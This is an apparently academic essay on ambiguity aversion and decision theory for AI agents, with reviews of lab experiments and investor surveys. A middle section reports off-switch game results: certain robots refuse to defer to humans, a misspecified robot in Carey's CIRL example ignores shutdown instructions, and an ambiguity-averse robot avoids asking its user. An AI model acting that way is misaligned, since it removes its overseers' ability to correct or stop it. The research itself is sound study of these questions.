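The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds its regret was high, at 39.6, which equals the loss from choosing the poorer arm 99 times at 0.4 each time. It stays cautious there because the poorer arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so choosing it gives the agent no information about the trap.

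Aryal and colleagues do not ask whether this kind of caution depends on how well off the agent is. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, applies their formula to that question. There are two possible histories and two agents, each with two evaluators:

- Agent 1 takes the lower of the average payoff, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and twice the second payoff.
- Agent 2 takes the lower of the average payoff, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and half the second payoff plus 0.5.

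| Agent | Payoffs | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 / 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.8 / 0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both agents value any sure amount between 0 and 1 at that amount. Agent 1 prefers a sure 0.1 to its act, but adding 0.2 to every payoff makes it prefer the act, which it then values at 0.4, to the sure 0.3. The same addition has the opposite effect on Agent 2, which prefers its act to a sure 0.45 before the addition but prefers the sure 0.65 to the act afterward.

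A higher baseline payoff can change an agent's choices because evaluators can have different scale factors. When every payoff rises by 0.2, the value given by an evaluator with scale λ rises by 0.2λ, so an act gains 0.4 if its worst evaluator has a scale of 2 and 0.1 if that scale is 0.5. Under variational preferences every scale is 1, so all acts gain equally and a higher baseline never changes the agent's choices. An infra-Bayesian agent may become bolder with a higher baseline, more cautious, or neither. Its response may also change as it learns, because observations alter the scales and offsets.

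### Certainty about what people want

An AI assistant can be unsure of its user's preferences as well as its environment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximize a human's utility but does not know how much utility an action would bring her. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let her approve the action or switch the robot off.

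In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) illustrates the game with an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for a user called Alice. In the first version, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the assistant thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time and then gains 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In the second version, her utility lies between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the more confident assistant gains only 0.5 by asking, compared with 8 before.

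Asking never hurts in this example because Alice always answers correctly and the assistant always understands her. Neth also considers an assistant that sometimes mistakes yes for no, or no for yes. With his numbers, the less confident assistant should still ask if it makes this mistake less than about 31% of the time, and the confident assistant should ask if it does so less than about 1.2% of the time.

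Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about the action's utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × S − |μ| × C,

where S measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true utility, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Certainty removes the first term. A robot that is sure of its user's preferences can then only lose from her mistakes, so it defers only if she makes none. This robot maximizes expected utility and has no aversion to ambiguity at all, yet it acts more boldly as its uncertainty shrinks.

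The robot may be certain for reasons other than knowledge. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns from a human's choices between pairs of options. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty should never defer to a human who makes random errors. If asking carries any penalty, it should never defer even to a perfectly rational human.

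They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices and estimated the human's utility in one of four ways. The robot that kept only a best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. The three methods that kept some measure of uncertainty led to broadly similar decisions, including deferring. All four methods used the same data, so the first robot never deferred because it had no way to represent its uncertainty, not because it had more information.

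Designers also can't ensure deference by keeping the robot ignorant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too much uncertainty is of little use, because it can't pick good actions to propose. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. A fully informed AI never needs to defer, but giving the AI less information, or the human more, can also weaken the AI's incentive to defer.

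Aversion to ambiguity can itself make an agent avoid human input. Neth notes that ambiguity-averse agents sometimes refuse free information, and a small example, not from Neth, shows how. A maxmin robot knows that an action has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 0. It values the action at 5 and prefers it to a safe 4. It could first ask a user whose answers are right with some unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7. After either a yes or a no, the chance that the action is good could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Judging by the worst case, the robot would then value the action at 3 and settle for the safe 4. It therefore prefers to act now, without asking. It avoids the answer because the answer adds ambiguity, and an agent with no aversion to ambiguity would not mind hearing it.

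### When every model is wrong

If none of the agent's models is correct, more data can make the agent confident of something false. Suppose the shop agent's new pricing plan really brings in $100 in 55% of weeks, but its first model puts that figure at 80% and its second at 20%.

The agent starts with equal weights and runs the plan for 100 weeks, of which 55 are successful. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the first model by four, and each failure divides them by four. With ten more successes than failures, the odds end up at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. They would still end up above 400,000 to one from a starting weight of 0.3, so a maxmin agent with the earlier range of weights becomes just as sure. If someone now offers the agent a sure $60 a week instead of the plan, it refuses because it expects the plan to pay $80 a week, although the plan actually pays $55. Before the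 trial, it would have valued the plan at $50, or at $38 under the maxmin rule, and taken the $60.

The statistician Robert Berk described the general pattern in 1966. Under certain conditions, beliefs settle on whichever model is closest to the truth in relative entropy, even if it is not very close. The worst-case set of Van Oosten and Wang then shrinks around that wrong model. Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other, so it doesn't reveal that the closest one fits the data poorly. Checking the first model against the data would reveal this, because 55 successes is more than six standard deviations below the 80 it predicts.

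Similar errors can stop the results on deference from holding. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which the robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its model of human rewards. In half of those cases, the error leads it to take an action worth -50 to the human. The robot's beliefs never converge on the truth, and it ignores shutdown instructions because its beliefs give it no reason to follow them. No strategy gives the human a positive average reward. If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown instructions, the human can get an average reward of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the states in which the shutdown button works.

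An agent can also guard against the possibility that all of its models are wrong. Van Oosten and Wang add to each model every distribution within a chosen relative entropy of it, and the agent plans for the worst of these as well. In the shop example, a relative entropy limit of 0.159 is just large enough to include the true 55%. The agent then values the plan at about $55, so it takes the sure $60.

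Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use a cost instead of a fixed radius. Their agent values an act at

V(f) = min over all p of (E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q)),

where Q is the set of models that it takes seriously, R is relative entropy and λ here sets how fast the cost rises. They call the distributions outside Q a "protective belt". Plain maxmin preferences over Q have no such belt, so however pessimistic they make the agent about which of its models is right, they give it no protection if none of them is. Suppose the shop agent has linear utility in dollars and has narrowed Q to the 80% model. With λ = 50 it values the plan at about $59 and again takes the sure $60.

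The radius and λ are both fixed in advance and do not change as data come in. After 100 weeks the agent no longer doubts which model to believe, but this other caution is as strong as it was at the start.

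## Laboratory tests of whether people mind ambiguity less when better off

A higher utility baseline can make an agent less averse to ambiguity under Xue's rules and many forms of the smooth ambiguity model, but never under maxmin or variational preferences. Baillon and Placido designed the first direct tests of which group of models fits people, and Fabbri and colleagues cite the results as their reason for modeling ambiguity aversion that falls as the baseline rises.

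### Adding winning balls to an urn

The main version of the experiment uses an urn with 20 balls. Five are red, five are black, and the other ten are yellow or green in unknown proportion, with at least one of each. A correct bet on the color of one ball pays €30, and a wrong bet pays nothing.

For each bet, participants went through a list of 21 choices between the bet and a lottery with a stated chance of winning the same €30. The point where someone switches gives their matching chance, the known chance of winning that they find as attractive as the bet. Because the bet and the lottery pay the same prize, the matching chance does not depend on how much that person values money.

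Suppose someone's matching chance for yellow is 20%, and red is then made a winning colour too. This raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points whatever the composition of the urn, so expected utility also rises by the same amount in every case. Someone with constant ambiguity aversion must therefore have a matching chance of 45% for "yellow or red", and 70% if black wins as well. Higher matching chances than these mean that the person minds the ambiguity less when the prospects are better.

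A companion test changes the scale instead of the baseline. Removing the red and black balls doubles the chance of drawing yellow, whatever the composition. If scale doesn't affect the person's aversion, the matching chance should double too.

The table shows both tests worked out for three agents, with €30 worth 1 unit of utility. The maxmin agent considers every composition from one to nine yellow balls. The other two think one and nine yellow balls are equally likely and rule out the rest.

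| Winning colors | Maxmin | Multiplier, θ = 0.4 | Smooth, φ(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Yellow or red | 30% | 45% | 48% |
| Yellow, red or black | 55% | 70% | 74% |
| Yellow, after removing red and black balls | 10% | 33% | 40% |

The maxmin and multiplier agents each gain exactly 25 and 50 points when red and black start to win, while the smooth agent gains more. When the red and black balls are removed, the multiplier agent's figure less than doubles because it is more cautious about larger stakes.

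### What the participants chose

Baillon and Placido recruited 78 people at Erasmus University Rotterdam, with an average age of 21.5. They left out eight who had chosen a plainly worse option at least three times. Participants received €5 for coming plus the outcome of one of their choices. The average total was €21.50.

The remaining 70 were slightly averse to ambiguity on average. For someone who is neutral, the matching chances for a bet and its opposite add up to 100%, but here the averages added up to between 94% and 97%. When extra colors won, matching chances rose by more than they would under constant aversion. The average excess was 2 to 4 percentage points in each of four comparisons, so if the prediction under constant aversion were 45%, the actual figure would be about 48%.

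Baillon and Placido also classified each person, treating aversion as constant if the matching chances were on average within 5% of the prediction.

| Participants | Aversion falls | Constant | Aversion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity averse | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Roughly neutral | 11 | 18 | 6 |
| Ambiguity seeking | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 31 | 29 | 10 |

Premise 1 of the argument for boldness is about people who are averse to ambiguity, and it held for barely half of the 29 such people in the sample. With so few people, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%. Still, people whose aversion fell clearly outnumbered those whose aversion rose.

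### Distorted probabilities and a stock index

People often give too much weight to small known chances and too little to large ones. This habit, called probability weighting, can be mistaken for a change in ambiguity aversion. Because people treat certainty differently from other chances, Baillon and Placido kept at least one yellow and one green ball in the urn so that no bet was certain to win or lose. They calculated that, under a standard weighting formula, the remaining distortion of the baseline test would stay under 5%, so they chose 5% as their margin.

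The distortion goes in the same direction as the finding. A calculation that is not in their paper uses the strength of weighting they estimated for their own participants (an exponent of about 0.55) and assumes that all nine compositions are equally likely and that there is no ambiguity aversion. The matching chance still exceeds the prediction by about 1.5 points when red also wins and by about 3 points when red and black both also win. These gaps are a large part of the average excess they observed.

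Baillon and Placido accept that weighting could explain the averages, and they trust the individual results more. But a distortion of 3% or 4% uses up most of the margin on one side, so a small additional error is enough to classify someone as having falling aversion, while it takes a much larger deviation to classify them as having rising aversion. However, a different weighting formula fits their data slightly better, and under that formula the baseline test has no distortion.

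The method of payment may also have hidden some ambiguity aversion. Participants were as likely to be paid for a bet on yellow as for one on green, so anyone who thought of the session as a single gamble was already hedged. Before each session, a participant drew and signed two envelopes that determined which choice would count, and the envelopes stayed closed until the end. Fixing the choice in advance should make people less likely to think of the session as a single gamble, but may not prevent it.

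The experiment also included bets in which the urn's composition depended on whether the Dutch stock index would rise or fall during the session. Participants were neutral to ambiguity on average for these bets, so the experiment could not test whether being better off reduces aversion to this kind of ambiguity. This limits how well the results apply to the shop agent, because its uncertainty about customers is more like uncertainty about a stock market than about an urn filled in secret.

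Other experiments with stock indices have found stronger attitudes to ambiguity. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, report that people avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely. This result and the urn experiment's finding that aversion falls as prospects improve can both be true, because the urn experiment adds a known chance to the same ambiguous event, whereas a likelier movement of the index is a different ambiguous event.

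### From a better chance to more money

The urn experiment improved the bets by raising the chance of winning the same €30, which adds equal utility in every state, but it didn't make participants richer. The results therefore bear on premise 1 when "better off" refers to utility. They can't show directly whether participants would have taken more ambiguous bets with another €1,000 in the bank.

Baillon and Placido tried to infer the effect of money from participants' attitudes to risk. They asked for the certainty equivalents of lotteries with known odds, then added €10 or €20 to every outcome. For 50 of the 70 participants, the certainty equivalent rose by about the amount added, as it does under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The wealth definition of falling aversion applies only to people with CARA preferences.

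| CARA participants | Falls with wealth | Constant | Rises with wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Risk neutral | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Risk loving | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 18 | 18 | 14 |

Among the 19 CARA participants who were averse to ambiguity, aversion fell with wealth for seven, stayed constant for four and rose for eight.

The row for risk-averse people shows the opposite of what variational preferences other than maxmin imply. Under those preferences, ambiguity aversion falls as extra money shrinks the stakes in utility. The multiplier agent in the first table, for example, is less cautious when the stakes are smaller. Its matching chance for yellow is 20% in the full urn, which is more than half of the 33% in the smaller urn.

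When the experimenters added losing balls, so that every possible chance of winning fell in proportion, participants' average matching chance fell by 1 to 3 percentage points more than that proportion. Thirty-four people showed this pattern clearly and ten showed the reverse. If extra money shrinks the stakes in the same way as losing balls do, risk-averse people who show the more common pattern become more averse to ambiguity as they grow richer.

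But money, unlike losing balls, raises the utility of both winning and losing as well as shrinking the gap between them. The inference from the urns is sound only if the higher baseline has no effect of its own, and the baseline test suggests that for many people it does have one. Of the 34 people whose matching chances fell more than in proportion, 25 also became less averse when the baseline rose, so for them the two effects of money work against each other.

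A constructed example shows that the inference can even give the wrong sign. Suppose an agent has CARA utility u(c) = 1 − e^(−αc), with α set so that the first €30 has utility 0.5. The agent follows the smooth ambiguity model with φ(x) = 25x − 1/x, and thinks a bet that pays €30 is equally likely to have an 80% or a 20% chance of winning.

| Situation | Matching chance |
|---|---|
| Original bet | 40% |
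| Both possible chances halved | 17% |
| Original bet, with €30 more wealth | 50% |

The halved bet has a matching chance below 20%, so the experiment's method would classify this agent's aversion as rising with wealth. Yet giving the agent another €30 almost eliminates its aversion to the original bet. Some of the ten risk-averse people in the "rises" column could be like this. Their urn choices are still evidence against variational preferences, but the classification by wealth is weak evidence of how they would respond to having more money.

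The small amounts also make the CARA label less informative. An agent with logarithmic utility and €10,000 in savings does not have CARA, but its certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of €10 is about €5, and receiving another €20 changes that by far less than a cent. The experiment can't distinguish such an agent from one whose choices would be the same at every level of wealth.

The experiment is therefore relevant to an AI agent with growing resources only if those resources add about the same utility to every outcome, which a larger budget usually does not do. The experiment also measured how people value bets of a fixed size, so it provides no evidence on whether they would stake more. A more direct test would give money to randomly chosen people, then offer everyone the same set of bets, some with known odds and some with unknown odds. Comparing the money's effects on the two kinds of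 bet would help separate a change in ambiguity aversion from a change in risk aversion.

### Gains and losses

Another way to change the baseline is to turn gains into losses. Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, offered 45 students at Tilburg University bets on Ellsberg's two urns. In some bets the students won either €10 or nothing, and in others they lost either a sum of money or nothing. The researchers first used each student's choices between lotteries to find the loss that mattered as much to that student as a gain of €10.

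If winning €10 is worth 10 units of utility, the gain bet pays 10 or 0 and the loss bet pays 0 or −10, so each payoff is 10 units higher in the gain bet. An agent that satisfies weak certainty independence, as all variational agents do, must therefore choose the same urn in both bets.

In two choices each, the students picked the urn with known odds an average of 1.49 times for gains and 1.20 times for losses. They showed strong ambiguity aversion for gains, but the results for losses were statistically consistent with no aversion. Ambiguity aversion was therefore greater with the higher baseline, the opposite of what premise 1 requires.

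Trautmann and Wakker explain the difference by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position (the reference point) and treat ambiguity differently on each side of it. In their model, aversion can still be constant within gains and within losses. Constant aversion within gains would not explain the urn results in Rotterdam, where no bet could lose money. Both findings can hold if aversion to ambiguity jumps when losses turn into gains and then falls as the gains improve.

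### Rival experts and different prizes

The participants in the Rotterdam experiment were also better off only in that they were more likely to win, so either their welfare or the odds themselves could have changed their attitude to ambiguity. König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023), in *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, again found choices that conflict with certainty independence and its weaker form. They call for models in which the attitude to ambiguity depends on the chances of winning. If the odds matter rather than welfare, a richer agent that faces the same odds has no reason to become bolder.

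Varying the prizes as well as the odds helps with this problem. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, did so with 189 students at Bocconi University in Milan. The students heard two "experts" disagree about an urn of unknown composition, a situation close to that of an agent with rival world models. One choice was between a known 50% chance of €35, with €1 otherwise, and the same payoffs from an urn where one expert put the chance of €35 at 90% and the other at zero. In other choices, the known chance was 10% or 90%, or both payoffs were a tenth as large.

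The students disliked disagreement between the experts. On average, they valued a bet that paid €25 or €4 with equal known chances at €12 to €13, but only at €10 to €12 when one expert was certain it would pay €25 and the other was certain it would pay €4. At most about 5% chose as if the less favorable expert had to be right, as a maxmin agent that takes both experts seriously would.

Berger and Bosetti then fitted the smooth ambiguity model to all participants' choices together. In the fitted model, absolute ambiguity aversion falls as expected utility rises, while relative ambiguity aversion stays constant. The journal version, *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty* (2020), reports the same two properties. Berger and Bosetti also caution against an exponential φ, the form that matches multiplier preferences when the states are models.

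The finding that absolute ambiguity aversion falls as expected utility rises depends partly on the form of the fitted functions. If relative ambiguity aversion is constant at the estimated value of about 0.53, then absolute aversion is 0.53 divided by expected utility, so it has to fall. A more flexible function allows constant absolute aversion, but the estimates from it were far from that case.

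A more serious limitation is that the calculation sets the students' wealth outside the laboratory to zero, so "better off" means larger prizes or better odds. The fitted curves also cover only outcomes up to €35. If the same curves applied to savings, the typical student would satisfy Cherbonnier and Gollier's condition and, when richer, would still accept the bets they accepted when poorer. But the fitted aversion to gambles with known odds also falls with wealth, so ambiguity aversion alone could not explain this willingness to bet.

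## Surveys of wealth, competence and ambiguity aversion

Students in a laboratory differ little in wealth, so the experiments in Rotterdam and Milan improved the bets rather than making the participants richer. Surveys can compare people who differ more in wealth, and a large Italian survey provides evidence against premise 1.

### Wealthier investors in Italy

In *The Role of Intuition and Reasoning in Driving Aversion to Risk*, Butler, Guiso and Jappelli (2011) used 2007 interviews with 1,686 clients of the bank Unicredit, each of whom had at least €10,000 there. The interviewers described Ellsberg's two urns, with an imaginary prize of €1,000 for guessing the color of a ball, and asked which urn the client preferred and how strongly. About 52% preferred the urn with known odds, and Butler and colleagues classed them as ambiguity averse. About a quarter were indifferent, and 13% preferred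 the urn with unknown odds.

Wealthier clients were more likely to be ambiguity averse than less wealthy clients of the same age, sex, education, marital status, region and style of decision-making. In a probit model, a standard model for yes-or-no answers, the coefficient on the logarithm of household wealth is 0.134, with a standard error of 0.033. For a typical client, the chance of being ambiguity averse is about 4 percentage points higher with twice the wealth, and about 64% rather than 52% with ten times the wealth.

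The results were different for known risks. Wealthier clients said they would take more financial risk for a higher return. But wealth made no clear difference when clients were asked to choose between their present wage and a job with equal chances of doubling it or cutting it by a third. This second result fits constant relative risk aversion, under which richer people still accept larger gambles in euros.

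Butler and colleagues suggest that the rich are more averse to ambiguity because they have more to lose than the poor, and a mistake about unknown odds could make them poor. But nobody could lose money in the urn question, where the worst outcome was to win nothing. The explanation works only if wealthy clients formed a habit of avoiding ambiguity with larger sums and applied it to this bet too.

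The question also measures whether people are averse to ambiguity better than it measures how averse they are. A risk-averse CARA agent with multiplier preferences, for example, becomes less averse to ambiguity as it grows richer but still chooses the urn with known odds, so a survey of such agents would class all of them as averse. Many people with a faint preference, however, probably call themselves indifferent. If so, and if aversion weakened with wealth, a larger share of rich respondents than of poorer ones should have been indifferent, and a smaller share averse.

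The three groups of answers add up to about 90% of clients, yet the model covers all 1,686. The remaining tenth presumably gave no answer and were counted as not averse. If they were mostly less wealthy clients, part of the link between wealth and ambiguity aversion reflects who answered the question.

### What portfolios reveal

How people invest may be a poor guide to their ambiguity attitudes, so the fact that rich people hold more uncertain assets may not mean they are less ambiguity-averse. In *Ambiguity Preferences and Portfolio Choices*, Bianchi and Tallon (2014) matched about eight years of monthly records from a French insurer with a survey in which its clients chose between imaginary lotteries with known and unknown odds. They found only weak evidence that ambiguity-averse clients were less likely to hold any risky assets. Among clients who held some, the ambiguity-averse ones had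 a share of risky assets 7% higher, against an average share of 56%.

Their explanation is that investors know higher returns come with higher variance, but don't know how much of each to expect. Suppose an investor has a relative risk aversion of 4. Under their formula, her best share in the risky asset is

(m + σ²/2) / (4σ²),

where m is the average return above the safe rate and σ² is the variance. The market may be calm (m = 4%, σ² = 0.02), normal (6%, 0.04) or wild (8%, 0.06). An investor who simply assumes a normal market invests 50%. For any share below 75%, however, the calm market is the worst case, because its lower return hurts more than its lower variance helps. An investor who prepares for the worst case therefore plans for a calm market and invests 62.5%. She stakes more because of her aversion to ambiguity, so anyone who judged her attitude from her portfolio would get it backward.

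Other surveys have found different results. Bianchi and Tallon describe an American panel in which ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own stocks and held a smaller share of their wealth in them. An early version of a Dutch study found no link between ambiguity aversion and owning stocks. The published version, *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016), reports that ambiguity-averse people were less likely to own stocks only if they saw stock returns as highly ambiguous.

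The surveys disagree partly because they measure different things. In Bianchi and Tallon's model, ambiguity aversion can make people less likely to own any stocks, yet raise the share of the portfolio that stock owners hold in stocks. The Dutch result also suggests that ambiguity aversion should matter only for people who perceive ambiguity, and a question about urns does not measure whether they do. Neither point fully explains the smaller stock holdings in the American panel. The surveys also differ on whether risk aversion and ambiguity aversion go together. People who disliked risk were more likely to dislike ambiguity in Italy, but not in France.

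### Why richer people may differ from people who become richer

Premise 1 is about how one agent changes as it becomes better off, whereas the Italian survey compares different people at one time. Wealth could make individuals less ambiguity averse even if wealthy people are more averse than others on average. Suppose that 100 people are ambiguity averse and 100 are not, and that cautious people save more, so 60 of the first group become wealthy but only 40 of the second. If wealth changes nobody's attitude, 60% of the wealthy are averse, compared with 40% of the rest. If becoming wealthy instead makes ten of the 60 lose their aversion and affects nobody else's attitude, 50% of the wealthy are averse, which is still more than the 40% among the rest.

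Attitudes could affect wealth through investment returns. Bianchi and Tallon found that ambiguity-averse clients earned about 0.014% more per month, which compounds to about 1.3% over eight years. That is far too little to explain the Italian pattern, but saving habits and choice of career could matter much more.

Education and experience also complicate the comparison. More educated Italian clients were slightly more likely to be ambiguity averse, but this link faded once Butler and colleagues controlled for wealth, so education and wealth are hard to separate. Clients who relied mostly on intuition were about 13 percentage points less likely to be ambiguity averse than those who combined intuition with reasoning. The model includes that trait but no measure of financial literacy or investing experience. The survey also can't show how escaping poverty affects ambiguity aversion, because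 every client already had €10,000 in the bank.

The Italian result is therefore real evidence against a simple rule that richer people are less averse to ambiguity, but weak evidence about the effect of giving someone money. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of giving an AI agent a larger budget. That budget usually comes from an owner's decision rather than from years of saving, so the processes through which cautious people end up wealthy need not apply.

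### Betting on one's own judgment

A more capable AI agent resembles a person with more knowledge rather than more wealth. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) proposed that when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject where they feel knowledgeable. They called this the competence hypothesis.

In their first experiment, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions and stated how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on the answer and betting on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Someone 75% sure of an answer, for example, could instead draw from a bag in which 75 of 100 chips won. The lottery's odds were exact while the student's confidence was a vague judgment, so an ambiguity-averse person should always take the lottery. Students playing for money bet on their answer in 29% of choices when their confidence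 was at most 50%, and in 55% when it was at least 75%. For unpaid students, the figures were 22% and 69%.

Confidence and knowledge rose together in that experiment, so Heath and Tversky next looked for questions on which people know a lot but are probably wrong, such as which film will win an Oscar. They asked 108 students to make such predictions. When students thought a prediction was less than 50% likely to be right, they backed their own judgment 61% of the time on subjects they knew well and 36% of the time on others.

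The closest parallel to growing competence is an experiment with 23 students who knew a lot about either politics or football, but not both. Each student ranked sets of three bets with equal stated chances: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery. Because each student judged both subjects, differences in wealth or education between students cannot explain the rankings.

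| Bet | Average rank (1 is best) | Share that would have won |
|---|---|---|
| Strong subject | 1.64 | 60% |
| Lottery | 2.12 | 69% |
| Weak subject | 2.23 | 64% |

The bets the students liked most won least often. The students were overconfident about both subjects, and more so about the one they knew well. Knowledge made them bolder, meaning more willing to choose an ambiguous bet over one with known odds, and this cost them money.

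Heath and Tversky tested whether people prefer bets on familiar events only because they think those events are likelier than they admit. They asked 68 Stanford students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some priced a bet that New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart by air, and others priced the opposite bet. Anyone who overrates one side should underrate the other, so mistaken beliefs should cancel out on average. Across twelve such pairs, students offered an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, such as the distance from Beijing to Bangkok. They therefore offered nearly 20% more for familiar bets than for unfamiliar ones, but about as much for a coin toss with the same prize, at $7.

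Doubt about an estimate can also pull the estimate itself toward the middle. Heath and Tversky asked people to imagine working for an insurer and having estimated a 1% chance that a product was defective. Of those told that they felt confident in the estimate, 45% expected to revise it upward, compared with 75% of those told that they felt considerable uncertainty. When the estimate was 90%, doubt led more people to expect to revise it downward. An agent that becomes more confident in its estimates may therefore start to accept bets it is likely to win, only because it no longer lowers its estimates of their odds and without any change in its attitude to ambiguity.

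Competence also doesn't remove ambiguity aversion. Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) point out that earlier tests confounded a bet's ambiguity with whether it depended on the person's own ability. They separated these factors in three experiments and found that each had its own effect. When the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about their own ability, participants preferred a clear bet on chance to an ambiguous bet on their ability. *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, an incentivized survey of investors, found that people who were more averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be more averse about others, from a familiar company's stock to a cryptocurrency. This correlation suggests a lasting personal trait, though average aversion could still be lower for the familiar stock.

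### Whether ambiguity aversion needs a comparison

In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) argued that ambiguity aversion comes from comparing an ambiguous bet with a clearer one, or oneself with people who know more. One study asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a ticket that might win $100 on a draw from a bag of chips. One bag held 50 chips of each color and the other held an unknown mix. Some students priced both tickets, while others saw only one.

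*Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) reports prices from another study, in which participants valued the known bag at almost $10 more than the unknown one when the two were priced together, but not when they were priced separately. It compares these prices with those from its own study of 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University, with a prize of $55. The students priced draws from several bags or mixtures of bags, but the table includes only the first price from each group, given before any comparison.

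| Study | Condition | Known mix | Unknown mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and Tversky | Both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |
| Fox and Tversky | One bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner | First bag, version 1 | $15.33 | $5.42 |
| Arlo-Costa and Helzner | First bag, version 2 | $13.65 | $6.40 |

At Carnegie Mellon, even students who had not yet seen the known bag valued the unknown one at less than half as much. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox* (Chow and Sarin, 2001) found that ambiguity aversion was smaller without a comparison but did not disappear. In *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* (Dolan and Jones, 2002), 93 people valued gambles for £10 with chances of winning from very low to very high, and the results did not support the comparative ignorance hypothesis.

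Fox and Tversky allowed for some of this. A person who sees only the unknown bag may think of a fifty-fifty bag unprompted, especially if they have seen the puzzle before. That is plausible, but it makes the strong claim hard to refute, because any aversion found without a comparison can be attributed to an imagined one. It is safer to conclude that comparison often increases ambiguity aversion but is probably not its only cause.

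Even this weaker conclusion is a problem for the theories in the earlier sections, because maxmin, variational and smooth preferences all give an act one value regardless of the alternatives. If comparison changes the value, a person's certainty equivalent for an ambiguous bet depends on which other bets they have just considered. The shop agent faces its new plan alongside a usual plan with a long record, and a human manager would probably be most ambiguity averse in that setting.

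### Whether the causes apply to AI agents

Evidence that more capable people are bolder supports the same prediction about AI agents only if the agents share the cause of that behavior or have copied the behavior without its cause.

Heath and Tversky explain the effect of competence mainly by credit and blame. An expert who wins a bet gets credit for knowledge and can blame a loss on bad luck. A novice gets little credit for a win, because it looks like luck, and is blamed for a loss, because it looks like ignorance. An agent trained only on profit doesn't get these extra payoffs, since a dollar earned by luck counts the same as one earned by skill. But people who score an agent's work can easily reintroduce them by rewarding apparent knowledge and penalizing apparent ignorance.

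Suppose the shop's owner trains the agent on a score equal to profit, minus $30 whenever an untried plan fails. The agent gives its two models equal weight, so it expects the new plan to fail half the time, and the plan's expected score is 50 − 15 = $35. The agent takes the sure $40 instead. After a year of good results, the owner is more willing to blame a failure on bad luck and deducts only $10. If further training teaches the agent this new score, the plan's expected score rises to $45 and the agent chooses it. An observer would see the agent become bolder as it proved its competence, even though it maximized its expected score throughout, had no aversion to ambiguity and learned nothing new about customers.

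The opposite effect is also possible. Heath and Tversky accept that failure is probably more embarrassing for experts than for novices when experts are supposed to know all the facts. If people come to expect near-perfect work from a capable AI system and penalize its mistakes more heavily, training could make it more cautious as it improves.

An AI agent can have good reason to compare itself with those who know more, whether or not it feels anything like human discomfort. If a better-informed person or system is available, the agent may do better to ask than to guess. If the better-informed party is on the other side of a deal, such as a supplier who knows next month's costs, the offer itself may be a bad sign. An agent that became more capable than its advisers and rivals would have fewer such reasons to hold back, but no gain in capability would have this effect if its rivals improved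 just as fast.

Heath and Tversky's other suggested cause is experience. People generally do better in situations they understand, and may expect the same from bets where understanding gives no advantage. Reinforcement learning could reproduce this cause more directly than the others, since it rewards an agent for whatever has worked. If the agent's stated confidence already matches its success rate in each field, a further preference for familiar fields doesn't increase its reward, so training shouldn't create one. If the agent is overconfident in unfamiliar fields, caution there increases its reward, and it may learn to be cautious. The students were most overconfident on their strong subject, so training on outcomes might well have taught them the opposite preference.

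*Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* proposes instead that betting draws attention to questions people cannot answer, and that they avoid the bet when those questions are unpleasant to think about. Rewarding an AI agent for outcomes does not obviously give it a similar discomfort.

A language model may show the same preference without any of these causes, even if it has nothing to be embarrassed about. It could imitate the preference from its training text, in which people defend their choices, explain why they stick to what they know and discuss Ellsberg's urns. Later training on human ratings could strengthen the pattern if raters penalize wrong guesses more on obscure subjects than on familiar ones, or weaken it if they reward decisiveness.

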